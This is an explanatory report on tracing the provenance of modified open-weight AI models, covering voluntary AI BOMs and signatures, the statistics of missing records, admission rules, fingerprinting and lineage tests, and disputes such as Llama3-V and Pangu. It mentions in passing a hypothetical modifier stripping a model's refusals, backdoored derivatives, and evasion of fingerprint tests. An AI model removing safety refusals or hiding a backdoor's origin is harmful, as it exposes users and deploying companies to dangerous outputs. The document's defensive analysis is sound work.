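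No one seems to have counted how many published merges outsiders can reproduce exactly, but an approximate check is possible. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) sample matching positions in a merged model and its suspected parents, then calculate which proportions fit best. For Monarch-7B, a merge that involved random discarding, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It can therefore detect badly wrong proportions in a recipe, but not a small, deliberate edit. It also needs the right list of candidates. In a test that left out another model's true parent, the calculation gave 44% of the weight to a grandparent.

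## Why voluntary records fail when people remove them

Smallbits, who made the 4-bit copy of Heron-Free, could have signed a complete conversion record at almost no cost. Quietfox, who removed the refusals, had reasons to leave no record at all. The case against relying on voluntary records starts from this difference and has four premises:

1. A model runs equally well without its records.
2. Any change to the weights invalidates the original developer's signature.
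3. Deleting or falsifying a record costs almost nothing.
4. The people with the most to hide gain the most from doing so.

If all four hold, harmful derivatives will mostly have no records or false ones, and accurate records will mostly describe models that nobody needed to worry about. Verifiers can't reliably treat a missing record as a warning, because many honest modifiers don't keep records either.

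### How well the premises hold

Models run equally well without their records, because the software that runs them ignores the AI BOM and the signature file. A developer could instead hide an identifying mark, called a watermark, in the model itself. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites tests in which quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning could make some watermarks undetectable. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also points out that the developer has to add the watermark before release, so it can't help with models that are already public.

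A modified model does lose its original signature, unless the modification is published as a separate adapter, but this happens whether the modifier is honest or dishonest. Neither the loss of Aldermoor's signature nor the presence of a new one therefore distinguishes smallbits from quietfox.

A modifier can easily delete a record from their own repository, but can't delete copies that other people hold. Google Cloud describes a tool, k8s-aibom, that generates AI BOMs for the models a company is running. It separates what someone declared from what the software inferred, and saves the result in storage that only the tool may write to. Quietfox could not have deleted such a record from Marlowe's systems. Leaving out the parent on Hugging Face also has a small disadvantage for the modifier, because the derivative then doesn't appear among the parent's descendants, where users might find it.

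Some entries are harder or riskier to falsify than others. Anyone can invent a list of training data, but forging Aldermoor's signature requires Aldermoor's key or login. Someone who falsifies a conversion record risks being caught, because others can repeat the conversion. But Liu and Tsai point out that whoever quantizes a model usually supplies the full-precision file, the importance matrix and the metadata. A signed record then shows which matrix that person used, but not that the matrix was harmless.

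The premise about motives is strongest for people who plant backdoors or break a licence. They need the model to stay useful but its origin to be hard to see, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that modifications can achieve both. The premise is much weaker for people who remove refusals, since many of them advertise the model's origin. Quietfox put "Heron" in the new model's name, presumably because a well-known parent attracts users. Some harmful derivatives will therefore have accurate records of their origin.

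### What a missing record tells a verifier

Suppose a hub has 1,000 derivatives, of which 50 are harmful, and none of the harmful ones has a record. A verifier who picks a model at random has a 5% chance of getting a harmful one.

If 5% of the 950 honest derivatives have records, 902.5 of them, on average, do not. The chance that a model without a record is harmful is then

50 ÷ (50 + 902.5) = 5.25%

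The verifier has learned almost nothing from the missing record. If 95% of the honest derivatives have records, only 47.5 lack them, and the chance becomes

50 ÷ (50 + 47.5) = 51.3%

The harmful models are the same in both cases. Only the behaviour of honest modifiers has changed.

The assumption that no harmful model has a record is too neat, given how easily people can copy or invent one. A more general formula is

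P(harmful, given no record) = h(1 − f) ÷ [h(1 − f) + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

where h is the share of derivatives that are harmful, a is the share of honest ones with records and f is the share of harmful ones with records.

| Honest derivatives with records | Chance of harm if no harmful one has a record | Chance of harm if half the harmful ones have records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.25% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
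| 80% | 20.8% | 11.6% |
| 95% | 51.3% | 34.5% |
| 99% | 84.0% | 72.5% |

Most of the increase comes at high adoption rates. In the middle column, raising adoption from 5% to 50% adds about four percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds thirty. The first honest modifiers to keep records therefore do little to make other people's missing records suspicious.

In one odd case in the right-hand column, half the harmful models have records but only 5% of the honest ones do. A missing record is then mildly reassuring, because harmful models are more likely to have records.

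The results also depend on how common harmful models are. If only 5 in 1,000 models are harmful, and none of those has a record but 95% of the others do, a model without a record has about a 9% chance of being harmful.

In August 2025, about 30% of all models on Hugging Face declared a parent. If 30% of honest derivatives had records, a missing record in the original example would raise the estimated chance of harm from 5% to 7%. Signatures are much rarer than declared parents, so a missing signature is even weaker evidence of harm.

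### When buyers treat silence as bad news

Economists have argued that honest people should disclose voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even as a monopolist who will never see the buyer again. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

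The same reasoning applies to a group of sellers. Suppose five modifiers have models of quality 1 to 5 and none discloses it. Users expect the average, which is 3, so the owners of the 4 and the 5 gain by disclosing. The undisclosed models now average 2, so the owner of the 3 discloses as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the owner of the 2 follows. Only the worst model remains undisclosed, and users can correctly infer that its quality is 1. If this happened on model hubs, adoption would rise until a missing record indicated low quality.

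Published models meet few of the conditions this argument needs. One is that buyers can check a disclosure afterwards at little cost. Marlowe could measure a refusal rate, but it couldn't check a list of training data. Grossman reasons that honest sellers would guarantee any claim that is free to check, and that buyers would ignore a claim without a guarantee. Quietfox gave Heron-Free away, so it couldn't back its claims with a refund.

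Grossman also considers products whose quality is hard to check but whose breakdowns are easy to see. Sellers of these products can guarantee against breakdowns instead. A company that sells modified models could promise to compensate Marlowe if the model gave dangerous instructions, but a hobbyist is unlikely to offer that.

Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. Smallbits may have no idea what data went into Heron, so an empty dataset field could mean that it doesn't know rather than that it is hiding something. Disclosure must also take little effort, but a good record takes time that an unpaid modifier may not want to spend.

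Finally, users can infer a model's quality from a developer's silence only if they agree on what counts as better. Some want a model that refuses dangerous requests, and others want one that doesn't. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses this kind of uncertainty about an audience's preferences. It also cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Well-known AI developers may likewise feel they have nothing to prove, so their silence doesn't reliably indicate a bad model.

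Even when the conditions hold, people don't fully draw the conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in a very simple game with 212 students. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or stay silent, and then the other player guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate.

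In theory, players should hide only a 1. In the experiment, they revealed a 3 in 88.6% of cases but a 2 in only 40.8%. The hidden numbers averaged 1.58, but guesses about them averaged 2.02, so a player with a 2 gained almost nothing by revealing it. The guesses barely improved over 45 rounds, and a second study with 120 people gave similar results.

Telling the guessers the true number after each round moved play towards full disclosure. Showing them how often players had revealed and hidden each number also improved their guesses and led to more disclosure. A hub could do something similar by publishing what share of the models later found to be harmful had records, and the same figure for other models. It would first need a reliable way to find the harmful ones.

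### Rules that refuse undocumented models

A company can use a rule instead of relying on its staff to be suspicious. If Marlowe's servers rejected every model without a signed record, it wouldn't matter whether the engineer on duty found a missing record worrying.

Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built such a rule for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines, or cluster. Before the cluster loads a model, it checks four things:

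- The model comes from the company's internal store.
- The cluster's operator signed it.
- It has an AI BOM signed with the operator's key.
- The AI BOM declares an Apache-2.0 or MIT licence.

Mikhalev runs a daily test with seven jobs. The cluster admits one and refuses the other six, each for the rule it breaks. It also refused a model with a valid signature from the trusted key because the model's AI BOM declared the GPL version 3 licence.

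Enforcing such a rule is therefore technically easy. Because the operator signs the AI BOM, somebody at the company has approved the model even if its modifier is anonymous. But the operator may have copied the licence from the model card, so a restricted model that a modifier had relabelled as MIT would pass unless the operator noticed.

According to DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), people sign and verify container images (packaged programs) but almost never AI models, even though a poisoned model file can run code on the machine that loads it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks model signatures. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes a tool for container images that administrators configure separately for each section of a cluster. An image refused in one section might therefore still run in another.

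A hub could quickly get many more people to adopt records by rejecting uploads that lack a signature or a declared parent, but this would also give dishonest modifiers a reason to invent records. Quietfox could claim to have trained Heron-Free from scratch and sign it with a new key. In the formula, f would rise along with a, and once the two are equal, the verifier can infer nothing from a missing record. The hub would also have to check the entries, for instance by comparing the weights with those of known models.

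Refusing every model without a record turns away fewer harmless models as record-keeping spreads. In the example with 1,000 derivatives, this rule would turn away about 18 harmless models for each harmful one at 5% adoption, and about one at 95%. Companies that apply the rule early give up the most choice, but they also give modifiers a reason to start keeping records.

### Browser warnings

Over about a decade, web browsers have moved from labelling insecure connections to something closer to refusing them. Secure connections use HTTPS, which prevents others on the network from reading or changing a page. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits using HTTPS in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

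For years, Chrome labelled pages without HTTPS "Not Secure". It now asks for the user's permission before opening such a page on a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced the change in October in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. They explain that users can overlook a label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. A badge on a model's page would appear before the download, but users could overlook it just as easily.

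Thompson and colleagues say high adoption made the stricter rule feasible. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Chrome doesn't warn about private sites, such as those on office networks, because their owners can't easily get the necessary certificates. It also doesn't repeatedly warn people about sites they visit regularly, and users can turn the warnings off.

Model records are roughly where HTTPS was in 2015 if we count declared parent models, and far behind that if we count signatures. They are also harder to verify. Chrome can detect by itself whether a connection uses HTTPS, though this doesn't show that the site's owner is honest, and it has no equivalent way to check a claim about training data.

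### Code signing on phones

Android has long required developers to sign their apps, but it accepts keys that they create themselves. Google is now adding identity checks. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that since 30 September, certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have accepted apps from participating stores only if the developer is verified. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027.

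Google's *Android developer verification* justifies identity checks for developers with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources, meaning those outside an official store, than on Google Play. But Google has a commercial interest in its own store, and the comparison doesn't show how much malware the checks would prevent.

Android users can still install apps from unverified developers after several extra steps and a 24-hour wait. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, calls this a side door for power users. The campaign Keep Android Open claims that there is no opt-out, which this option contradicts. Its stronger objection is that developers must register with Google, pay a fee and hand over government identification. A similar rule on a model hub would fall heavily on the unaffiliated hobbyists who make many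 of the quantized copies.

### Credentials for photographs and video

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record of origin and edits to an image or video. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that 15 of 6,845 images examined had such a record in July 2026, or 0.22%. At that rate, a missing record would raise the chance of harm in the earlier example from 5% to 5.01%.

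The World Privacy Forum warns that a picture can seem less trustworthy because it lacks C2PA metadata. At current adoption levels, this would mostly hurt honest photographers.

Some people deliberately strip the labels from AI-generated media, as Poynter notes, but records also disappear by accident. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* describes an older test in which some sites kept the metadata of images at their original size but lost it when they rescaled them. Someone who quantizes a model can accidentally lose its records in much the same way.

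Platforms may not read a label even when nobody has removed it. In a March 2026 study described in IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as artificial, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database calls the voluntary C2PA system "effectively useless" if social media platforms don't implement it. An AI BOM is similarly useless to a company if its software doesn't read it.

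One remedy is to make records recoverable after someone removes them. Guidance from the US NSA and partner agencies (2025) describes doing this for media by adding a watermark and matching a fingerprint of its content. Developers could try something similar with weights, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that people can circumvent methods for tracing models, while adding that these methods are still informative in many cases. Recovering a record doesn't make its contents reliable, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the C2PA specifications fall short.

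### People who run models privately

Refusing models that lack provenance records works only where someone controls what gets in, such as at a hub's upload page, a company's cluster or a phone's installer. Someone who downloads Heron-Free to a home computer avoids all of these checks except the hub's, and can avoid that one by getting the file from another site or a friend.

Programs for running models at home, such as llama.cpp, could warn about missing records before loading a file, as Chrome now does for insecure sites. This might help small businesses and hobbyists who have no rules of their own. But llama.cpp is open source, so anyone who disliked the warning could remove it or keep using an older version.

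A warning also helps only people who want to avoid the danger. Marlowe didn't know its assistant lacked refusals, so a rule against undocumented models could have protected the company and its customer. A person who downloads Heron-Free to get dangerous instructions already knows the refusals are gone and has no reason to care whether the model has a record.

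## Identifying a model's parent from its weights

Quietfox left the parent field empty and later deleted Heron-Free, but Marlowe still has the 4-bit copy. Its weights are Heron's, fine-tuned once and then rounded, so most are still close to the originals. Researchers have developed tests for this kind of resemblance, some of which need only a model's answers. A developer can also plant a mark in a model before release and look for it later.

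*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* defines robustness and uniqueness as the two properties that a good test needs. Robustness means that a derivative still resembles its source after modification, and uniqueness means that an unrelated model does not resemble it, even if it has the same architecture. Uniqueness probably matters more in practice, because a false match can lead to a public accusation.

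### Marks planted before release

Researchers use the word "fingerprint" both for marks that a developer plants and for features that a model has anyway. A common kind of planted mark is a secret prompt with a fixed, odd answer. Aldermoor could have used one like this:

1. Before release, it invents ten meaningless prompts and randomly picks an answer to each from a list of 100 words.
2. It trains Heron to give those answers, and publishes a hash of the prompts and answers so that it can later prove it chose them in advance.
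3. It puts the prompts to a suspect model and counts the matches.

The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the suspect has no connection to the marked model, in which case each answer has a 1% chance of matching. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many matches as were observed if the null hypothesis is true. For four matches out of ten, it is about 2 in a million. This is not the probability that the suspect is unrelated to Heron, which also depends on how likely a connection was before the test.

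The usual measure is the fingerprint success rate, which *EverTracer* (2025) defines as the share of queries that produce the planted answer. In *DNF* (2026), the rate was 100% before further fine-tuning and between 62% and 91% afterwards, depending on the model and the data. Unrelated models never gave the planted answers, and 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered the fingerprint by accident. *CTCC* (2025) reports accidental trigger rates of 2.4% and up to 10% for two earlier methods.

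Marks differ a lot in how well they last. *PREE* (2025) found that two older kinds of mark almost vanished after extensive fine-tuning, while its own stayed above 50%. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the tested models with 3 or 7 billion weights kept their marks. Both papers tested their own methods.

Planting a mark also changes the weights, which according to *AttnDiff* (2026) can introduce vulnerabilities or make the model worse at unfamiliar tasks. Aldermoor planted no mark in Heron, so it has to rely on what a derivative inherits from Heron.

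### Comparing two sets of weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, while training from scratch starts from random ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether two models are related. The null hypothesis is that the models started from separate random weights. Models that did so count as unrelated even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

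Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The 40th unit in one model has no reason to resemble the 40th unit in a separately trained one, but ordinary fine-tuning leaves each unit where it was. The test works like this:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other, and find the best one-to-one pairing.
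3. Calculate how closely the pairing follows the original order.
4. Convert the result to a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

The third step uses a rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [h(h² − 1)]

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer had only five units and the pairing swapped the last two. Then Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 score at least that high, so the p-value is 5 ÷ 120, or 4.2%. With thousands of units, a pairing that even roughly follows the original order is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

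Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama, which makes 210 pairs. Their test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One derivative, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself received. They also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different starting weights, and the test correctly found no relation.

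These p-values are exact as long as one of the two models was trained in a standard way. Aldermoor knows how it trained Heron, so it could rely on a match without trusting quietfox. But the test requires the weights of both models, which must share an architecture, and someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat it. A second test from Zhu and colleagues works across different architectures and despite some disguises. It doesn't give exact p-values, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as p-values would be.

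Neither test can distinguish a parent from a sibling. Marlowe's file should match Heron, but also every other derivative of Heron. Publication dates can help, and a signature in a public log would let Aldermoor show that Heron existed first.

Bin Adil and Aamir have turned several published methods into a tool that anyone can run on a laptop. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. In a test on models whose makers had documented their origins, it ranked the right parent first in all 13 scored cases and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons. When the evidence is unclear, the tool reports that the evidence is unclear instead of naming a parent.

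The tool can read Marlowe's GGUF file. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its source and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. But at 4 bits, the rounding errors are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning, so the tool can't reliably distinguish a quantized copy of a base model from a quantized fine-tune. If Aldermoor added Heron to the database, Marlowe could probably identify it as the ancestor but might not learn that anyone had fine-tuned it.

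Researchers are still looking for better features to compare. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the weights, without running the model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing approaches can fail to tell models apart in many lineage comparisons, which is a reason to be cautious about perfect scores on small benchmarks.

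### Testing a model through its answers

If Marlowe's customer suspected that the assistant was a copy of Heron, the customer could question it but couldn't inspect the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation:

1. Choose random prompts whose next word is hard to predict.
2. Put them to the suspect and the candidate parent, and count how often both give the same next token.
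3. Do the same with the suspect and several control models, which are similar in purpose to the candidate but known not to be the suspect's ancestors.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that the suspect agrees with the candidate no more often than with that control.
5. Name the candidate as the parent only if the test rejects every one of these hypotheses, after a correction for their number.

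Suppose the assistant agrees with Heron on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 500. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is 4.5 standard errors and the p-value is about 4 in a million. With 520 matches instead of 600, the p-value would be about 19%, too high to distinguish Heron from the control.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found the parent of 80–90% of the derivatives. The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the named parents were correct on the more varied of the two benchmarks.

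With more prompts, the test found more parents, but its identifications became slightly less reliable. This can happen because the null hypothesis concerns similarity, not descent. Two medical models trained on much the same texts may be more alike than either is to the controls, and with enough prompts the test will detect that. A tiny p-value then correctly indicates unusual similarity, but it would be wrong to conclude that one model descends from the other.

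*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. A model tends to predict passages from late in its training slightly better than those from early on. Developers usually shuffle their data, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern in an unrelated model, even one trained on the same texts. The test's null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run, and its p-values are exact.

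Tests on over 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo gave p-values of at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. The tests also gave strong evidence that one Pythia model had been documented incorrectly, because its predictions followed the order of a different version of the dataset than its documentation names.

However, whoever runs the test needs the training order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. *Stemma* (2026) needs only the source model's next-token scores and ordinary text from the suspect model.

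| Test | Access required | Models tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mark in *DNF* | Secret prompts and the suspect's answers | Three marked models after fine-tuning | 9–38% of planted answers lost, none from unrelated models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 21 models, 210 pairs | None among the 69 related pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | 13 derivatives | No wrong parents, no false matches in 107 comparisons |
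| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the candidate and the controls | Over 600 | 5–10% of named parents wrong, 10–20% of derivatives missed |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect's predictions and the developer's training order | Over 40 derivatives | Weaker evidence in six cases |

All these tests cope fairly well with ordinary modifications, but deliberate evasion may defeat them, so a match is much more informative than the lack of one. Nikolić et al. and *Stemma* assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust.

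### Searching through many candidates

Marlowe may have no idea which model to compare with its own. Suppose it tries 1,000 unrelated models and accepts any match with a p-value below 1%. On average, it will find 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false parents. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^1000 = 99.996%

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall chance of a false parent at 1%, Marlowe should accept only p-values below 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The example's p-value of 4 in a million would still pass, but it would fail in a search of all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, where the threshold would be about 3 in a billion. The p-values that Zhu and colleagues report for related models are small enough to pass even that threshold.

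When there are several candidate parents, Nikolić and colleagues pick the one most similar to the suspect model and test it against all the other candidates and the controls. This limits coincidental matches, but no correction can remove real similarity caused by shared training data.

Adjusting for the number of candidates is harder when a tool has a measured error rate instead of exact p-values. If 107 independent comparisons produce no false match, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8% (at 95% confidence), or about 28 false parents among 1,000 candidates. The rate for Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is probably much lower, because the highest-scoring wrong parent reached only 0.66 and the tool requires 0.90 to declare a match. But a benchmark of this size can't show that the tool is safe for searching a whole model hub.

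Other evidence can shorten the list of possible parents. For example, the name Heron-Free-4bit suggests a single candidate. When Nikolić and colleagues tested one suspected parent at a time, nearly all the matches were correct.

### Disputes over undeclared parents

In May 2024 a Stanford University team released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Four days later, a GitHub user pointed out that it had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024).

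A shared configuration could mean that the team had copied only the design, but the models' behaviour was stronger evidence that it had copied the weights. Landian News' *Stanford Undergrads Apologize Amid Accusations of AI Research Plagiarism* reports that Llama3-V could read the ancient script on a collection of bamboo strips that researchers had scanned and annotated. tech360.tv's *Stanford Team Apologises to Chinese AI Model Developers for Plagiarism* (2024) adds that both models made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, which two models can easily learn separately. Two of the three team members apologised and said they would withdraw the model.

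The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025 did not end that way. An anonymous analysis under the name HonestAGI compared how much the attention weights vary in each layer of Pangu and of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and found a correlation of 0.927. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the analysis also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

Huawei denied the claim the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Huawei also said it had drawn on other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Code reuse could explain the copyright notice without any reuse of weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

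The correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret alone. It looks suspicious next to the range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 that Bin Adil and Aamir give for unrelated models, but that range comes from HonestAGI's own analysis. The correlation also doesn't measure how likely unrelated models are to score this high by chance. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and no neutral party was able to rerun it during the dispute, so the claim remains unproven.

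A Korean case from January 2026 shows that a similarity score can be badly misleading. The head of Sionic AI accused a rival company, Upstage, of deriving Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. The evidence was a similarity of up to 0.99 between the models' LayerNorm parameters, which are small sets of weights. Sionic AI withdrew that conclusion in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*.

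The error came from using cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers of similar size. The lists 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although one rises where the other falls and their correlation is −1. When Sionic AI calculated correlations instead, Solar and GLM scored about 0.01. A known derivative of GLM scored about 1.0, and an unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02. Comparing Solar with that unrelated model at the start would have exposed the problem, because their cosine similarity was also 0.99.

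In its defence, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials, Digital Today reports. Good records can therefore protect an honest developer from a false match.

Outsiders couldn't run weight tests in the clearest product case of 2026, because Cursor, which makes programming software, sold access to its model without publishing the weights. Cursor launched the coding model, Composer 2, in March. Users noticed references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

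A developer may be authorised to use a parent model that it hasn't declared. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. A lineage test could have identified the parent, but not whether Cursor had permission to use it.

### Finding the modifier

Even a perfect match between Heron-Free-4bit and Heron would only lead Marlowe back to Aldermoor, whose released model did refuse dangerous requests. The weights don't show who fine-tuned the model, and anyone with the same data and script could have made much the same change.

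A saved copy of Heron-Free would at best link Marlowe's file to the quietfox account. That name is a pseudonym, and Marlowe could also have read it from the parent tag on smallbits's repository.

In the disputes over Llama3-V, Pangu, Solar and Composer 2, the publisher was known from the start, and people argued only about where the model came from. Even after the Llama3-V apology, it was unclear who was responsible. Zhu and Zhao (2024) report that one of the two students who apologised said the third member had written the code, and that the pair were still waiting for him to respond. In Quietfox's case, by contrast, the parent is fairly easy to find, but no test on the weights can identify the person behind the account.

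## Anonymous modifiers and who answers for a signed record

If quietfox had signed Heron-Free, Marlowe would have had a key or an account name linked to the file. Whether that would have helped depends on who or what controls the key and what they could lose.

### What a verifier can do with a name

A signature checks out in the same way whoever made it. The practical differences come from the identity attached to it.

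| Identity behind the signature | What a verifier can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name in a certificate | Contact the signer, agree a contract, make a complaint | How carefully the certificate authority checked the name |
| Company domain | Find the company, and ask it to confirm the release | Which employee signed, and whether the domain really belongs to that company |
| Email login | Recognise the same account next time, and perhaps write to it | Who uses the account |
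| Hub account | Look at the account's other models, and report it to the hub | Who uses the account, and whether it has changed hands |
| Bare key | Recognise other files signed with the same key | Everything else about the signer |

If smallbits had signed every conversion with one bare key, Marlowe could tell that a new file came from the same source as the old ones, even if smallbits had moved to another hub. The company domain is less useful than it looks, because anyone can buy a domain that resembles Aldermoor's for a few dollars.

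### Why a throwaway name has nothing to lose

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when people can change their names for free. In its game, strangers meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see what each name did in the past, and newcomers replace a share α of the players after every round.

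With permanent names, a simple rule is enough: cooperate with everybody except a player who broke the rule in the last round. A cheat gains 1 point now. In the next round the cheat loses a point instead of winning one, which costs 2, but only if the cheat is still playing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

2(1 − α) ≥ 1

which holds as long as no more than half the players leave each round.

The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name, pass for a newcomer and cheat again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players for a while. Anyone who drops a name then has to go through that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than this once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes. Honest newcomers are therefore treated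 badly because other people can change their names.

In Help Net Security's *AIBOMs are the new SBOMs*, Marc Frankel, who runs Manifest Cyber, a company that sells AI BOM tools, suggests something like these dues for models. He would have companies refuse any model without a three-month track record on Hugging Face. This would give other users time to notice that Heron-Free had lost its refusals. But it would also keep an honest newcomer's work out of use for three months, and quietfox could meet the requirement just by waiting.

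Someone who has used a pseudonym for years has a reputation to lose, even if nobody knows their legal name. The uploader bartowski, whose files Liu and Tsai rebuilt, has at least four of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories. If users caught bartowski planting a backdoor, the account would lose an audience that a new one could take years to win back.

*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reputation system for open-source contributors that would score their security records and give more weight to work on widely used packages. Kalu and colleagues have not yet tested it, and two of their examples show how reputation can fail. In the XZ Utils case, someone contributed harmless work to a compression tool until the project made them a co-maintainer, then added a backdoor, which was discovered in March 2024. In July 2018, attackers stole the login of a maintainer of ESLint,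 a popular programming tool, and published malicious updates under that person's name. Kalu and colleagues exclude stolen accounts from their design, because a reputation system has to assume that the same person still controls the account.

### The parties in the Heron chain

Aldermoor would sign with a company domain or a certificate in its legal name. It could lose customers and staff if the refusal rate in a signed card were false, so its signature identifies the file and also gives Marlowe some reason to believe the number.

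Suppose smallbits has published several hundred conversions over two years. A signature linked to that account would be decent evidence that the 4-bit copy is an honest conversion, since one exposed fake would cast doubt on all the others. It wouldn't be evidence about the copy's refusals, because smallbits never claimed to have tested them.

Quietfox has one model and no history. Its signature would let Marlowe recognise quietfox again, but that doesn't help if quietfox never uses the name again. A cautious verifier should treat a valid signature from a week-old account much as it would treat a missing one.

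Marlowe doesn't sign anything, yet it's the easiest party to find, because its name is on the website.

### For and against anonymity

There are good reasons not to make everyone sign with a legal name. Friedman and Resnick mention whistleblowers, political dissidents and people with stigmatised diseases, all of whom may need to keep what they do in one setting from affecting them in another. Modifiers might have similar needs if, for example, they are patients who fine-tune a model on conversations about their illness, or people in a censored country who publish a model that answers forbidden questions. Many others wouldn't bother to upload a small adapter if they first had to send in a passport. South Korea once required large websites to check users' real names, but its constitutional court struck the rule down in 2012.

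The opposing argument is that the modifier chooses a risk that other people bear. In *Online Masquerade*, Véliz describes the general problem with online speech. Desirable speech should place little burden on the speaker and undesirable speech should place a heavy one, but anonymity makes the burden light for both.

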